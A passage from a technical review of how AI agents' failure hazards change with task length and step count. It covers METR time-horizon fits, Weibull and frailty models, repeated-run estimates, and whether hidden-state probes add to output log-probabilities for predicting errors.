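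The measured ratio has also changed. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), METR reported horizons of about 55 and 20 minutes for the same model in March 2026, a ratio of 0.36. The constant-hazard value of 0.32 lies between the old ratio and this one, so the ratio has moved too much for us to tell from it whether the hazard is constant.

Ord claimed only that the data did not yet justify anything more complicated than a constant hazard. He called for a formal comparison of the curves and left open whether the pattern would hold on other kinds of task. He also pointed out that human success rates did not follow this pattern. People succeeded on about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half, which under a constant hazard implies about 6% at 12 hours, but the observed rate was still above 20%. People may be better at repairing earlier mistakes. The human curve may also combine people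 of different abilities, which would slow its decline. Kwa and colleagues also encouraged people to give up on tasks they might not finish in a reasonable time, so a human failure is not always a mistake.

### A hazard that falls with task length

Hamilton (2026) replaced the exponential with the Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis with one more parameter, the shape k:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

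With k = 1, this is Ord's exponential. The hazard rises over time if k is above 1, as it does for a machine part that wears out, and falls if k is below 1. At k = 0.6, the hazard is 76% of its one-hour value at two hours and 40% at ten hours.

Every model Hamilton tested had a shape parameter below 1. Values were between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for humans. More capable models had lower hazards overall, but their shape parameters were no lower. Hamilton takes this to mean that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, and that people's risk of failure falls much more than agents' does. That reading treats task length as time within a run, but Zhao shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same falling hazard. Hamilton also warns that length and difficulty are almost the same thing in these data, and that the estimates for weak models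 are unreliable because those models fail nearly everything.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord abandoned the assumption of a constant hazard because the fitted Weibull shape was significantly below 1 for every model, which means the hazard declines. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because the exponential is a special case of the Weibull, so the Weibull always fits at least as well. The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it would be if each had attempted different tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that errors in the horizons are highly correlated between models because they all attempted the same tasks, so a peculiarity of those tasks could push every shape in the same direction.

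Claude Opus 4.5 had a very long 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, which is the pattern a low shape parameter would produce. Ord was confident that its shape parameter would be close to the human one, but the estimate was similar to those for other agents. He suspects that the data for any single model are too noisy to explain why.

### What the shape changes

Each curve below shows an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour. The curves differ only in their success rates on shorter and longer tasks.

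| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on four-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (constant hazard) | 19 minutes | 52 seconds | 6% |
| Weibull, shape 0.9 | 17 minutes | 33 seconds | 9% |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 9 minutes | 3 seconds | 20% |
| Weibull, shape 0.37 | 3 minutes | 0.04 seconds | 31% |
| Log-logistic, slope 1 | 15 minutes | 36 seconds | 20% |

At a shape of 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 0.15 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/1,160 of it. Under a constant hazard, these ratios are 0.32 and 1/69. For a given 50% horizon, a lower shape means worse results on short tasks and better results on long ones. The human shape of 0.37 fits the observation that puzzled Ord in 2025. With that shape and a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, the predicted success rate on 12-hour tasks is 22%.

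Success rates on very short tasks give a rough test of the agents' shape parameter. With a horizon of 59 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet should fail about 2% of ten-second tasks if its shape is 0.6, 0.4% if its shape is 0.9, and 0.2% if its hazard is constant. Kwa and colleagues report an average success rate of 1.00, to two decimals, on their tasks of 1 to 30 seconds. This suggests a shape closer to 0.9 or 1 for this model, at least if one curve can describe both these single-step tasks and the much longer ones.

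The shape also affects how long people would have to wait for reliable agents. In the version of his essay published by the research organisation Forethought, Ord notes that the horizons at all success rates grow by the same factor only if the hazard falls by that factor at all times. Hamilton's finding that the shape does not change as models improve is consistent with the hazard falling in this way. If the horizons keep doubling every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach a given length about three and a half years after the 50% horizon under a constant hazard, and almost six years after it at a shape of 0.6.

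Hamilton also compared the Weibull with METR's log-logistic curve and found that neither was clearly better. The Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, favoured the Weibull for seven models and the log-logistic for seven others. When he fitted all the models together, the log-logistic did slightly better. This result doesn't support a constant hazard, because the hazard of a log-logistic curve also falls on long tasks, whatever its slope.

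The two curves give very different horizons at high success rates. Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic's. Hamilton mentions factors of 10 and 100 but gives both for a success rate of 99.9%, so one of the rates must be a misprint. The size of the gap depends on how the curves run through the middle of the data. If a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 has the same 20% and 80% horizons as a log-logistic curve, their 99% horizons differ by a factor of about 4 and their 99.9% horizons by a factor of about 12. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he regards any 99% horizon as deeply uncertain. According to Hamilton, telling the curves apart at failure rates near 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

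### How firm is the fitted shape?

In March 2026, METR (2026) examined how much its horizons depend on modelling choices. It had just corrected its method, which had mistakenly penalised steep slopes and so made every curve slightly too shallow. The penalty had generally lowered 80% horizons, which probably explains at least part of the rise in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio from 0.25 to 0.36. The correction also reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

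A few failures on easy tasks can change the slope a lot. The logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, so when they occur, the fit becomes shallower at every task length. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only add successes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon therefore rose from about a tenth to more than a fifth, with no change in the results on longer tasks.

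Because of this sensitivity, the falling hazard could have a different explanation. Suppose 6% of runs fail however short the task is, perhaps because the agent misreads the instructions, and all other runs have a constant hazard. The 80% horizon is then about a quarter of the 50% horizon, the same ratio METR originally gave for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model's near-perfect record on the shortest tasks seems to contradict this, but those tasks came from a separate collection and ran with simpler software, and Kwa and colleagues noticed a sudden change in success rates between them and the tasks of more than a minute. METR tried a logistic curve with a 99.5% ceiling on success, but it did not try a constant-hazard (exponential) curve, with or without a ceiling.

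Errors in the task lengths also make the curve shallower. METR's collection had grown to 228 tasks by January 2026, but only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times (METR, 2026). METR's March analysis suggests that 80% of the estimated lengths are within a factor of four of the true length. If some tasks labelled as four hours really take one and others ten, success will appear to decline more gradually than it does, and the fitted shape parameter will be too low.

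METR estimated the size of this effect by adding more noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. For the Weibull fit to Claude Opus 4.6, the correction lowered the 50% horizon by 39%, to 6 hours 49 minutes, and raised the 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 14 minutes. Those horizons imply a Weibull shape parameter of about 0.66, up from 0.50 before the correction. On these figures, noise in the task lengths may explain part of the apparent decline in the hazard, but it does not explain all of it. METR warns that such extrapolations are very uncertain.

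METR also tested how well each curve predicts results on groups of similar tasks left out of the fit. A logistic curve with one slope for all models predicted best, and the Weibull and most of the other logistic versions did almost as well. The shared-slope curve puts the 80% horizon at about 0.19 of the 50% horizon for every model, well below the constant-hazard value. Giving each model its own slope made the predictions worse, so much of the variation in shape between agents may be noise. Noise would also be the simplest explanation for the shape of Claude Opus 4.5's curve.

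### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

The exponential, Weibull and log-logistic curves all assume that the chance of success follows a simple formula based on how long a task takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed this assumption using METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They fitted one flexible curve, shared by all the systems, that converts a task's length into its difficulty for AI. The curve can bend anywhere but never falls.

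The curve is close to a straight line in the logarithm of time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian tested their two models on groups of tasks left out of the fit, and both models scored better than the logistic curve with a shared slope on all 12 measures of predictive accuracy. Much of the gain came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

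A constant hazard cannot produce such a flat stretch. An agent with a half-life of 10 minutes should succeed on 87% of 2-minute tasks and 12.5% of 30-minute tasks. A log-logistic curve with the same half-life and a slope of 1 is only a little flatter, falling from 83% to 25%. No Weibull or log-logistic curve can fall, level off and then fall again on a logarithmic time axis.

The flat stretch seems more likely to come from tasks that happen to be similarly difficult for AI systems than from a real drop in the hazard. Such a drop would mean that agents hardly ever fail between the second and the thirtieth minute of human work and then begin to fail again. METR regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty in its horizons, and this choice also affects any hazard inferred from them.

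Nguyen and Fithian also found that repeated runs of the same task provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs would. In the data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent and the shared-slope curve gave the right chance of success for each task. Treating repeated runs as independent when comparing curves will therefore overstate the evidence for the curve that fits better.

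### The rate per step

Scoring each step shows more directly whether the hazard changes. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measures agents' reliability per step and reports an accelerating hazard, the opposite of what Hamilton found for human time. Serval's ledger experiment also found more first errors per step late in a run, though the later steps were partly harder. The projections in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* need care. The paper projects a 42% chance of success after eight steps from a mean reliability of 0.61 per step, but 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2%. The projection presumably averages over agents or tasks with very different reliabilities.

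Even if the hazard rises with each step, it can fall per minute of human work if the agent needs far fewer steps for the later hours of that work than for the earlier ones.

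## Can falling success rates show that the hazard changes within a task?

Falling success rates alone cannot show that the hazard changes within a task. Hamilton fitted Weibull curves whose hazard declines with task length, but each point on such a curve averages over many tasks, and tasks of equal length are not equally hard for an agent. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a declining hazard even if the hazard is constant within each task. To find out whether the hazard changes during a task, researchers have to run the same task several times or score every step.

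### How a mixture of tasks lowers the pooled hazard

Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a hazard of 0.01 at every step and the other half have a hazard of 0.10. The agent starts 500 runs of each kind. These are the expected numbers of runs at risk, rounded to whole runs:

| Step | Easy-task runs at risk | Hard-task runs at risk | Pooled hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 0.055 |
| 11 | 452 | 174 | 0.035 |
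| 21 | 409 | 61 | 0.022 |
| 51 | 303 | 3 | 0.011 |

After 20 steps the pooled hazard has dropped from 0.055 to 0.022, although no task's hazard has changed. Runs on hard tasks leave the risk set sooner, so the remaining runs are increasingly on easy tasks. This effect is well known in demography. Vaupel and Yashin (1985) explain in *Heterogeneity's ruses* that the individuals at highest risk in a cohort of people, animals or machines tend to die or exit first, so the pattern for the whole cohort can differ from the pattern for any individual.

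The usual model of this unobserved difference between tasks, or frailty, multiplies a shared hazard by a constant for each task:

h_i(t) = Z_i h_0(t),

where Z_i is large for hard tasks and small for easy ones. In a logistic hazard model, the equivalent is an extra term u_i on the logit scale, with one value per task and a variance that the analyst estimates. *Rethinking Individual Risk and Aggregation in Survival Analysis* (2026) points out a limit of this approach. Frailty scales the hazard up or down but cannot change its shape, so the model cannot represent a set of tasks in which some are risky during setup and others near the end.

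Mixing runs with different hazards can make the pooled hazard fall or hide a rise, but it cannot create a rise. This is because, in continuous time, the slope of the pooled hazard equals the average slope of the hazards of the runs still at risk, minus the variance of those hazards, and a variance is never negative. Vaupel and Yashin, in *The Deviant Dynamics*, give the same result for mortality, where death rates for individuals increase faster than the observed rate for their cohort. If a study follows the same tasks from the first step to the last, a rising pooled hazard is therefore much better evidence of a change within tasks than a falling one. This doesn't apply to METR's curves, which compare short tasks with different, longer ones.

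Frailty also makes improvements appear to fade. *How to interpret hazard ratios* (2026) gives the example of a trial where half of the patients carry a genetic risk factor. The treatment halves the hazard in both groups, from 0.1 to 0.05 without the risk factor and from 0.5 to 0.25 with it. The ratio of the pooled hazards starts at 0.5 but rises to about 0.70 by time 5, because more high-risk patients are still alive in the treated arm. Likewise, a change that halved an agent's hazard on every task would seem to lose some of its effect as runs got longer.

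### What a time-horizon curve leaves open

Zhao asks which hazards within tasks could lie behind METR's time-horizon curve, p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). For a slope β of 1, a short calculation gives one answer. Suppose each task has a constant hazard λ per human-minute, so the chance of completing a task of t minutes is e^(−λt). Suppose also that λ varies between tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean 1/h. The average success rate is then

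∫ e^(−λt) × h e^(−λh) dλ = h/(h + t) = 1/(1 + t/h),

with the integral running from zero to infinity. This is exactly METR's curve with a slope of 1. Anyone who read a hazard off that curve would conclude that it halves by the 50% horizon, although it is constant in every task.

Zhao uses classical results to show that such a mixture of constant hazards exists for every log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less and every Weibull curve with a shape of 1 or less. The Weibull result covers all of Hamilton's fits. Ord had mentioned the possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

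The more general result uses a model in which the chance of completing task i, of length t, is

p_i = exp(−Z_i (t/s)^k).

Here s sets the time scale and k is the Weibull shape within a task, so the hazard falls during a task if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. A log-logistic curve with slope β can come from any k of at least β, and a Weibull curve with fitted shape κ can come from any k of at least κ. A fitted shape of 0.6 therefore rules out only values of k below 0.6. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard and widely varying difficulty, the fitted Weibull shape was 0.53. Adding more tasks would not determine k, because values of 0.6, 1 and 2 can all produce the same success curve.

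The slope is at most 1 exactly when the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is at most a quarter. METR's shared-slope curve has a ratio of about 0.19 and hence a slope of about 0.83, which allows a falling, constant or rising hazard within tasks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original ratio of 0.25 allows a constant or rising hazard. The revised ratio of 0.36 corresponds to a slope of about 1.4 and allows only a rising hazard, so conclusions from a single model's slope can change when the estimates are revised.

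Measuring length by the number of steps the agent took would make this problem worse. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. Success would then fall with length partly because mistakes make runs longer.

### What repeated runs add

Two runs of the same task share its difficulty. In the example with hazards of 0.01 and 0.10, an agent completes 47% of 20-step tasks. If all tasks were equally hard, two runs would both succeed 22% of the time. With the mix of easy and hard tasks, they both succeed 34% of the time, because a success in one run suggests that the task is easy.

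A single 40-step run on the same mixture also succeeds 34% of the time, because two 20-step runs carry the same risk as one 40-step run when the hazard is constant. The long run would be riskier than the two short ones if the hazard rose during each task, and safer if it fell. Comparing repeated runs with longer runs can therefore show whether the hazard rises or falls within a task.

Zhao turns this comparison into an estimate of k. Let S(t) be the chance that one run of a task of length t succeeds, averaged over tasks, and let m₂(t) be the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed. If the runs are independent once the task is fixed, the proof takes two lines:

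p_i² = exp(−2 Z_i (t/s)^k) = exp(−Z_i (2^(1/k) t/s)^k),

and averaging over tasks gives m₂(t) = S(2^(1/k) t).

On a base-2 logarithmic time axis, the curve for two successes is the single-run curve shifted by 1/k. The shift is 1 if the hazard is constant and 0.5 if k is 2. The table shows three possibilities for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour and a slope of 0.8:

| Shape k within a task | Hazard during a task | One run succeeds on one-hour tasks | Two runs both succeed on one-hour tasks | Length at which both succeed half the time |
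|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | falls | 50% | 33% | 25 minutes |
| 1 | constant | 50% | 36% | 30 minutes |
| 2 | rises | 50% | 43% | 42 minutes |

When k is large, a task's success rate drops quickly from almost 100% to almost zero as the task gets longer. The average success rate over tasks can then fall as gradually as METR's curve only if tasks differ greatly in difficulty, and in that case repeated runs of the same task mostly have the same outcome. Nguyen and Fithian found this kind of agreement in METR's data, where 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures.

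A weaker result holds without assuming the Weibull form. If the average hazard up to time t never increases with t, the shift is at least 1 at every task length. A shift reliably below 1 is therefore evidence against a constant or falling hazard. A shift above 1 would not prove that the hazard falls, because the shift may vary with length.

Hazard models with one row per step have the same difficulty. With one run per task, a falling baseline α(t) and a large variance of the task effects u_i can fit the data almost equally well. Several runs of each task distinguish the two explanations, because only differences between tasks make runs of the same task more alike than runs of different tasks.

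### METR's runs reanalysed

METR has published the outcomes of individual runs in two releases, one with 170 tasks and a later one with 228. The releases share 155 tasks, so the later one is not an independent replication. Zhao estimated 1/k for 33 models in the older release and 20 in the newer one. Five of the models in the older release and ten in the newer one have a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, and the preprint calls these frontier models.

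Runs launched together can have the same outcome for reasons unrelated to difficulty, such as a shared server fault or nearly deterministic output. This makes the estimate of 1/k too small and can make a constant hazard appear to rise. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs from different batches, with batches separated by a gap of an hour between start times. The table counts the frontier models whose 95% interval for 1/k is entirely below 1, a result that suggests a rising hazard.

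| Pairs of runs used | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All pairs, only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| All pairs, only tasks with estimated human times | not available | 0 of 6 |

In the analyses that Zhao counts as formal evidence, no model's interval lies entirely above 1. The repeated runs therefore show no sign that agents' hazards decline within tasks, but they do not rule out a decline. For GPT-5 in the older release, pairs from different batches give an estimate of 0.30, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54. For Claude Opus 4.6 in the newer release, the estimate is 0.57, with an interval from 0.28 to 1.05.

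The main reason for doubt is that the estimates depend on whether the human times were measured or estimated. Using fewer tasks widens the intervals, but the estimates also move towards 1. The median over all models in the newer release is 0.66 with all tasks, 0.78 with measured times and 0.98 with estimated times. Both subsets have a higher median than the full set, so pooling them may lower the estimate. The comparison is rough because only 13 models had enough tasks with estimated times. Zhao suggests task composition and errors in the human times as explanations but does not confirm either.

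Another analysis of the same data gives similar numbers. According to Zhao, Merlet Echavarría found that the horizon at which four runs have a 50% chance of all succeeding is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the single-run horizon. In the frailty model this ratio equals 4^(1/k), so 1/k is about 0.61 to 0.63. The agreement supports the calculation but adds no new evidence about agents.

The estimates assume, among other things, that runs of the same task are independent once its difficulty is fixed. Using different batches removes only causes of agreement that are confined to one batch. For the older release's frontier models, the remaining correlation would have to be large, between 0.57 and 0.77, to raise an estimate of 1/k to 1. For the newer release, the range is 0.26 to 0.65. But Zhao's test for excess correlation within batches is weak, and in simulations it detected a true excess of 0.1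 at most 13% of the time.

The method also assumes that the distribution of difficulty is the same at every task length and that the success curve is log-logistic. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes casts doubt on both assumptions. The success rate of three runs gives a second estimate of 1/k, which can be used to check the first. The two estimates differed significantly for 3 of 31 models in the older release and 5 of 20 in the newer one, and only one of those eight was a frontier model.

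The value of k describes how the hazard changes during a task only if a long task behaves like a short one continued. Otherwise, a value above 1 means only that an agent's accumulated risk of failure grows faster than proportionally with the time a human needs for the task. This could happen without the agent getting worse as it works, if an eight-hour task contains harder problems than eight one-hour tasks do. METR's data are consistent with both harder problems in longer tasks and deterioration during a task. Telling these apart would require repeated runs on successively longer parts of the same task.

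The work is an unreviewed preprint. Its author says that AI assistants, mainly Claude, did much of the derivation, wrote the code and drafted the text. The author also reports personally checking the proofs and results, and takes responsibility for the work. The shift formula is short enough for readers to verify. The counts in the table deserve more caution until someone else has reproduced them, because they depend on many choices in the analysis.

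### Errors that follow errors

Scoring every step avoids human time altogether, but the share of wrong steps can increase during a run even if the first-error hazard is constant. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes this with a simple model. The error probability at a step is its value on an error-free prefix, q, plus a constant c times the sum of the error probabilities at all earlier steps. If q is the same at every step, the error probability at step t is

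q(1 + c)^(t − 1).

With q = 0.01 and c = 0.05, the overall error rate grows from 1% at the first step to 11% at step 50. The first-error hazard stays at 1% because a run in the risk set has no earlier errors to influence it. The paper presents the formula as a rough approximation and does not fit it to data.

Errors in agents' runs cluster strongly. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that the next step is wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step in software engineering, and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures are 5.3% and 58.1%. Frailty alone produces some clustering. In the example with hazards of 0.01 and 0.10, if runs continue after an error and no error influences any other, a step is wrong 5.3% of the time after a correct step and 9.2% of the time after a wrong one. Frailty alone could produce the 40.4% figure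 only if most errors came from runs in which about two steps in five are wrong. It is more plausible that one error makes the next more likely. The 3.0% figure is not a first-error hazard, because the run may already contain an error before the correct step.

Sinha and colleagues showed this influence directly by planting errors, and they call it self-conditioning. They also looked for it in annotated agent failures from three benchmarks, and estimated that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 48% on ALFWorld and 33% on WebShop resembled it. They acknowledge that judging whether a step is correct is subjective on these tasks. Removing old errors from the context may improve later steps, but it cannot prevent the first error.

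Serval's ledger experiments tested whether showing the true counter before each message repairs errors and whether it prevents them. In runs with a planted counter error, adding this reminder before every later message returned all 20 runs to the correct value within two steps. This repair does not change the first-error position. In a separate experiment with irrelevant text before every record, 15 of 20 runs made a counter error within 200 steps. None did when the true counter was also shown before each message, while 19 did when neutral text of the same length was shown instead. Here the reminder lowered the first-error hazard by preventing counter errors. The reminder came from the experimenter's records, which a deployed agent might not have.

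### Does the hazard rise on an error-free context?

In the running-sum task of Sinha and colleagues, each turn names one word, and the model looks up its number, between −99 and 99, and adds it to the total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in this test, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, which implies an average hazard of at least 4.5% per turn. Comparing this with the first turn exaggerates the rise in the hazard, because the total starts at zero, so the first turn requires only a lookup.

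To measure the effect of length separately, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with correct ones. Accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at the start. Because every run received a correct history, none left the risk set, so the loss of harder runs could not hide a rise in the hazard. The design's drawbacks are that the model did not necessarily write the history it was given, and that the additions get harder as the typical total grows from about 57 after one turn to about 570 after 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters remained almost perfect at turn 100 with a correct history, so any rise in their hazard over this range was small.

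The rise that Serval found after step 200 needed a similar check. The original analysis removed a run only at its first recognition error, so the context could already contain other kinds of mistakes. Serval later removed each run at its first error of any kind. This left 3 recognition errors in 2,682 steps before step 200 and 5 in 385 steps after it, a rise in the hazard from 0.001 to 0.013. On a second machine, there were 2 in 2,612 steps before step 200 and 5 in 414 after it. This evidence is suggestive at best, because each machine had only five late errors and the analysis was chosen after seeing the data. The later steps were also still partly harder. Error rates for the simpler work of copying codes and adding two numbers showed no clear rise, staying between 0.0037 and 0.0049 per step throughout the run.

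The 32-billion-parameter model in the same study behaved more like a mixture. Of its 20 runs, 5 made an error of some kind within 25 steps and 6 made none in 400. These counts imply a pooled hazard of at least 0.010 per step in the first 25 steps and at most 0.004 afterwards. The model may have become more reliable as it went on, or some ledgers may have been harder for it from the start. These explanations cannot be distinguished with only one run per ledger. The 8-billion-parameter model had only 2 runs at either extreme, but the difference between the two models was not statistically significant under Serval's strictest correction for multiple tests.

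Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on repetitive tasks of varying length without tools. In one task, the model replaces every letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet. In another, it adds two long numbers. In the third, it multiplies strings of Pauli operators, symbols from quantum mechanics with a short multiplication table, while keeping track of an overall factor. They usually posed 100 problems at each length and counted an answer as correct only if it was right throughout, so errors after the first did not affect the score.

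A constant error rate did not fit any of the 19 combinations of model and task. Success stayed high on short problems and then fell faster than an exponential. Under a constant rate, the gap between the lengths with 80% and 20% success is twice the length with 50% success. The measured gaps were 0.61 to 1.55 times that length. A stretched exponential (Weibull) curve fit best in 14 of the 19 cases. Its shape parameter is above 1 here, whereas Hamilton's estimates for METR's tasks are below 1. A mixture of easy and hard problems could not explain the difference from a constant rate, because it would make the decline more gradual.

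Hou and colleagues conclude that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones, but an error rate that depends only on position would produce the same curves even if steps failed independently. The curves also do not show that the hazard rises during an answer, because each length is a separate set of problems and the model might make more errors on a 100-letter string from the first letter onwards. The model also solved ten problems in each reply, so most answers came after others that could contain mistakes.

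An experiment with shorter pieces supports the idea that the error rate per symbol is higher in longer strings. Hou and colleagues split the Pauli strings into parts, had the model multiply each part in a separate prompt and then combined the results. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the string length at which half the answers were correct rose from about 80 symbols to 136 with two parts and 155 with three. If the error rate per symbol were constant, splitting would have made no difference, because the model still had to get the same number of symbols right. The success rates don't show whether the extra risk in long strings is present from the first symbol or builds up along the way. It should be possible to find out from the published raw records by locating the first wrong symbol in each answer and computing the hazard at each position.

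## Does a probe add anything to output log-probabilities?

A probe is worth having only if it picks up something that an observer can't get from the output probabilities, which can be read without any training. Both come from the same computation, in which the prefix determines the hidden states and the hidden state at the last position determines the probability of every possible next token. So if a probe reading rises before an error, the output probabilities may have shifted at the same moment.

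### The hazard as probability on wrong tokens

Suppose a checker can recognise a wrong token as soon as it appears, as with the digits of a sum. Let W(t) be the set of tokens that would be wrong at position t after an error-free prefix. The model draws its next token at random, so the true hazard is the total probability it puts on that set:

h(t) = Σ p(v | prefix), summed over all tokens v in W(t).

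Here p is the distribution the model samples from, after any adjustment such as removing unlikely tokens. Under greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most likely token, the hazard is either 0 or 1.

The log-probabilities give every p(v) but not W(t), so a probe can help only by indicating which tokens are wrong. Suppose the model puts probability 0.7 on the right digit and 0.3 on a wrong one. On another problem, it puts 0.7 on a wrong digit and 0.3 on some other digit. The entropy is 0.61 in both cases, and the most likely token has the same log-probability. But the hazard is 0.3 in the first case and at least 0.7 in the second.

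If the two cases are equally common, and the less likely digit in the other problem is the right one, entropy has an AUROC of 0.5. A probe that always identified the right digit would reach only 0.70, because even knowing the exact hazard does not reveal which digit will be sampled. A probe applied after sampling does not have this limit, which is one reason probes on finished answers score higher than forecasts.

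A model's hidden states need not distinguish right tokens from wrong ones. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) contrasts errors with refusals. The model itself determines whether it refuses, so its hidden states must encode the refusal. Correctness depends on whether the answer matches the world, and the model need not represent that match. In that study, a probe on the hidden state predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the strongest prompt-based baseline over all questions and 2.5 points less accurately on obscure ones, but both differences were within the noise.

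If a step is a line of reasoning, its hazard is an average over all the ways the model might write that line, but the next-token distribution describes only the first token. A hidden state may also contain information about what the model will write later in the line, so a probe could add more for such a step than for a single digit.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that the output probabilities are a function of the final hidden state, so the best possible predictor based on that state is at least as good as the best one based on the output. But a linear probe trained on a few hundred examples can easily do worse than entropy, which is a nonlinear function of the hidden state and needs no training. The best possible predictor based on the text is also at least as good as the best one based on the hidden states, because an observer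 with a copy of the model could compute those states from the prefix. Whether a probe adds anything therefore depends on what it is compared with.

### Two nested models

A fair comparison fits two hazard models to the same rows, with all predictors taken at the same lag:

without the probe: logit h(t) = α(t) + γ x(t − k)

with the probe: logit h(t) = α(t) + γ x(t − k) + β z(t − k).

The models are nested because the smaller one is the larger one with β set to zero. The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the difference between their maximised log-likelihoods. If the probe adds nothing and the tasks don't differ in unobserved ways, the statistic exceeds 3.84 in about 5% of samples.

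With several runs per task, this threshold is too lenient. In the earlier example of 20 runs per task with a correlation of 0.3, a statistic of 10 (p = 0.002) could fall to about 1.5 (p = 0.22) once the correlation is included. The test therefore needs to account for clustering by task, as the standard errors do.

A significant β can still be too small to matter, so the analyst also needs to measure the gain on tasks that neither model was fitted on. The natural measure is the gain in held-out log-likelihood, but it is hard to interpret when errors are rare. Suppose 1% of steps contain a first error, and a probe flags a tenth of all steps. The hazard is 0.046 in the flagged steps and 0.006 in the rest. The gain over a constant hazard is 0.0043 per step, which looks negligible, but this is equivalent to 0.43 per first error. Over 100,000 steps the likelihood-ratio statistic would be about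 870, yet the AUROC is only 0.68.

At each step, AUROC should compare the runs that fail at that step with the runs that pass it. Pooling all steps raises a predictor's score for detecting that late steps are riskier. Restricting the pairs to runs of the same task also removes differences in task difficulty, as the next section explains.

Gains in AUROC can only be small when the baseline is already close to 1. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* compares an output baseline with a model that also uses hidden states. Adding hidden states raised AUROC by 0.0016 for Qwen and 0.0040 for Llama on the identifier task, and by 0.0289 and 0.0596 on multiple-choice questions. All four confidence intervals for these gains lie above zero. On the identifier task, knowing which identifier Qwen had written was enough for an AUROC of 0.9826, which left little room for improvement.

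The last measure is calibration. If a probe is well calibrated, about 5% of the steps with a predicted hazard of 0.05 contain a first error. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on how the steps are ranked, and multiplying every hazard by ten leaves the ranking unchanged. Calibration matters for a monitor that stops a run when the risk exceeds a fixed level.

How the analyst combines the predictors can decide the result. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports a mistake of this kind in earlier versions of the work. The combined predictor compressed 24,576 hidden-state numbers together with a handful of output statistics, which kept almost no weight (0.011% in one dataset), so it was in effect the probe alone. Kirin later compressed only the hidden states and added the output statistics afterwards. Entering the probe reading as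 a single number, as in the formula above, also avoids the problem.

### Building the baseline in stages

The size of β depends on what x contains. If the analyst adds predictors in stages and reports the gain from the probe after each stage, readers can see which simple explanation accounts for that gain.

| Added to the baseline | Example | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Position and length so far | Step number, prompt length | The probe tracks how long the context is |
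| Log-probability of chosen tokens | Mean and minimum over the last 20 tokens | The probe detects unlikely wording |
| Entropy and margin, with their history | Current entropy, its recent change, its highest value so far | The probe repeats uncertainty already present in the output |
| Visible text | A classifier that reads the prompt and the prefix | Any good reader of the text could do the same |
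| Question difficulty | Number of proof steps needed | The probe recognises hard questions |

Another way to deal with length is to remove it from the hidden states. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses the hidden state at the end of the prompt to predict whether a model's first attempt at each of 444 programming tasks will be correct. For each of the 2,560 numbers in that state, it fits a straight line against prompt length and subtracts the fitted value. A probe could still use a curved relationship with length, so it helps to add a flexible length term to the baseline too.

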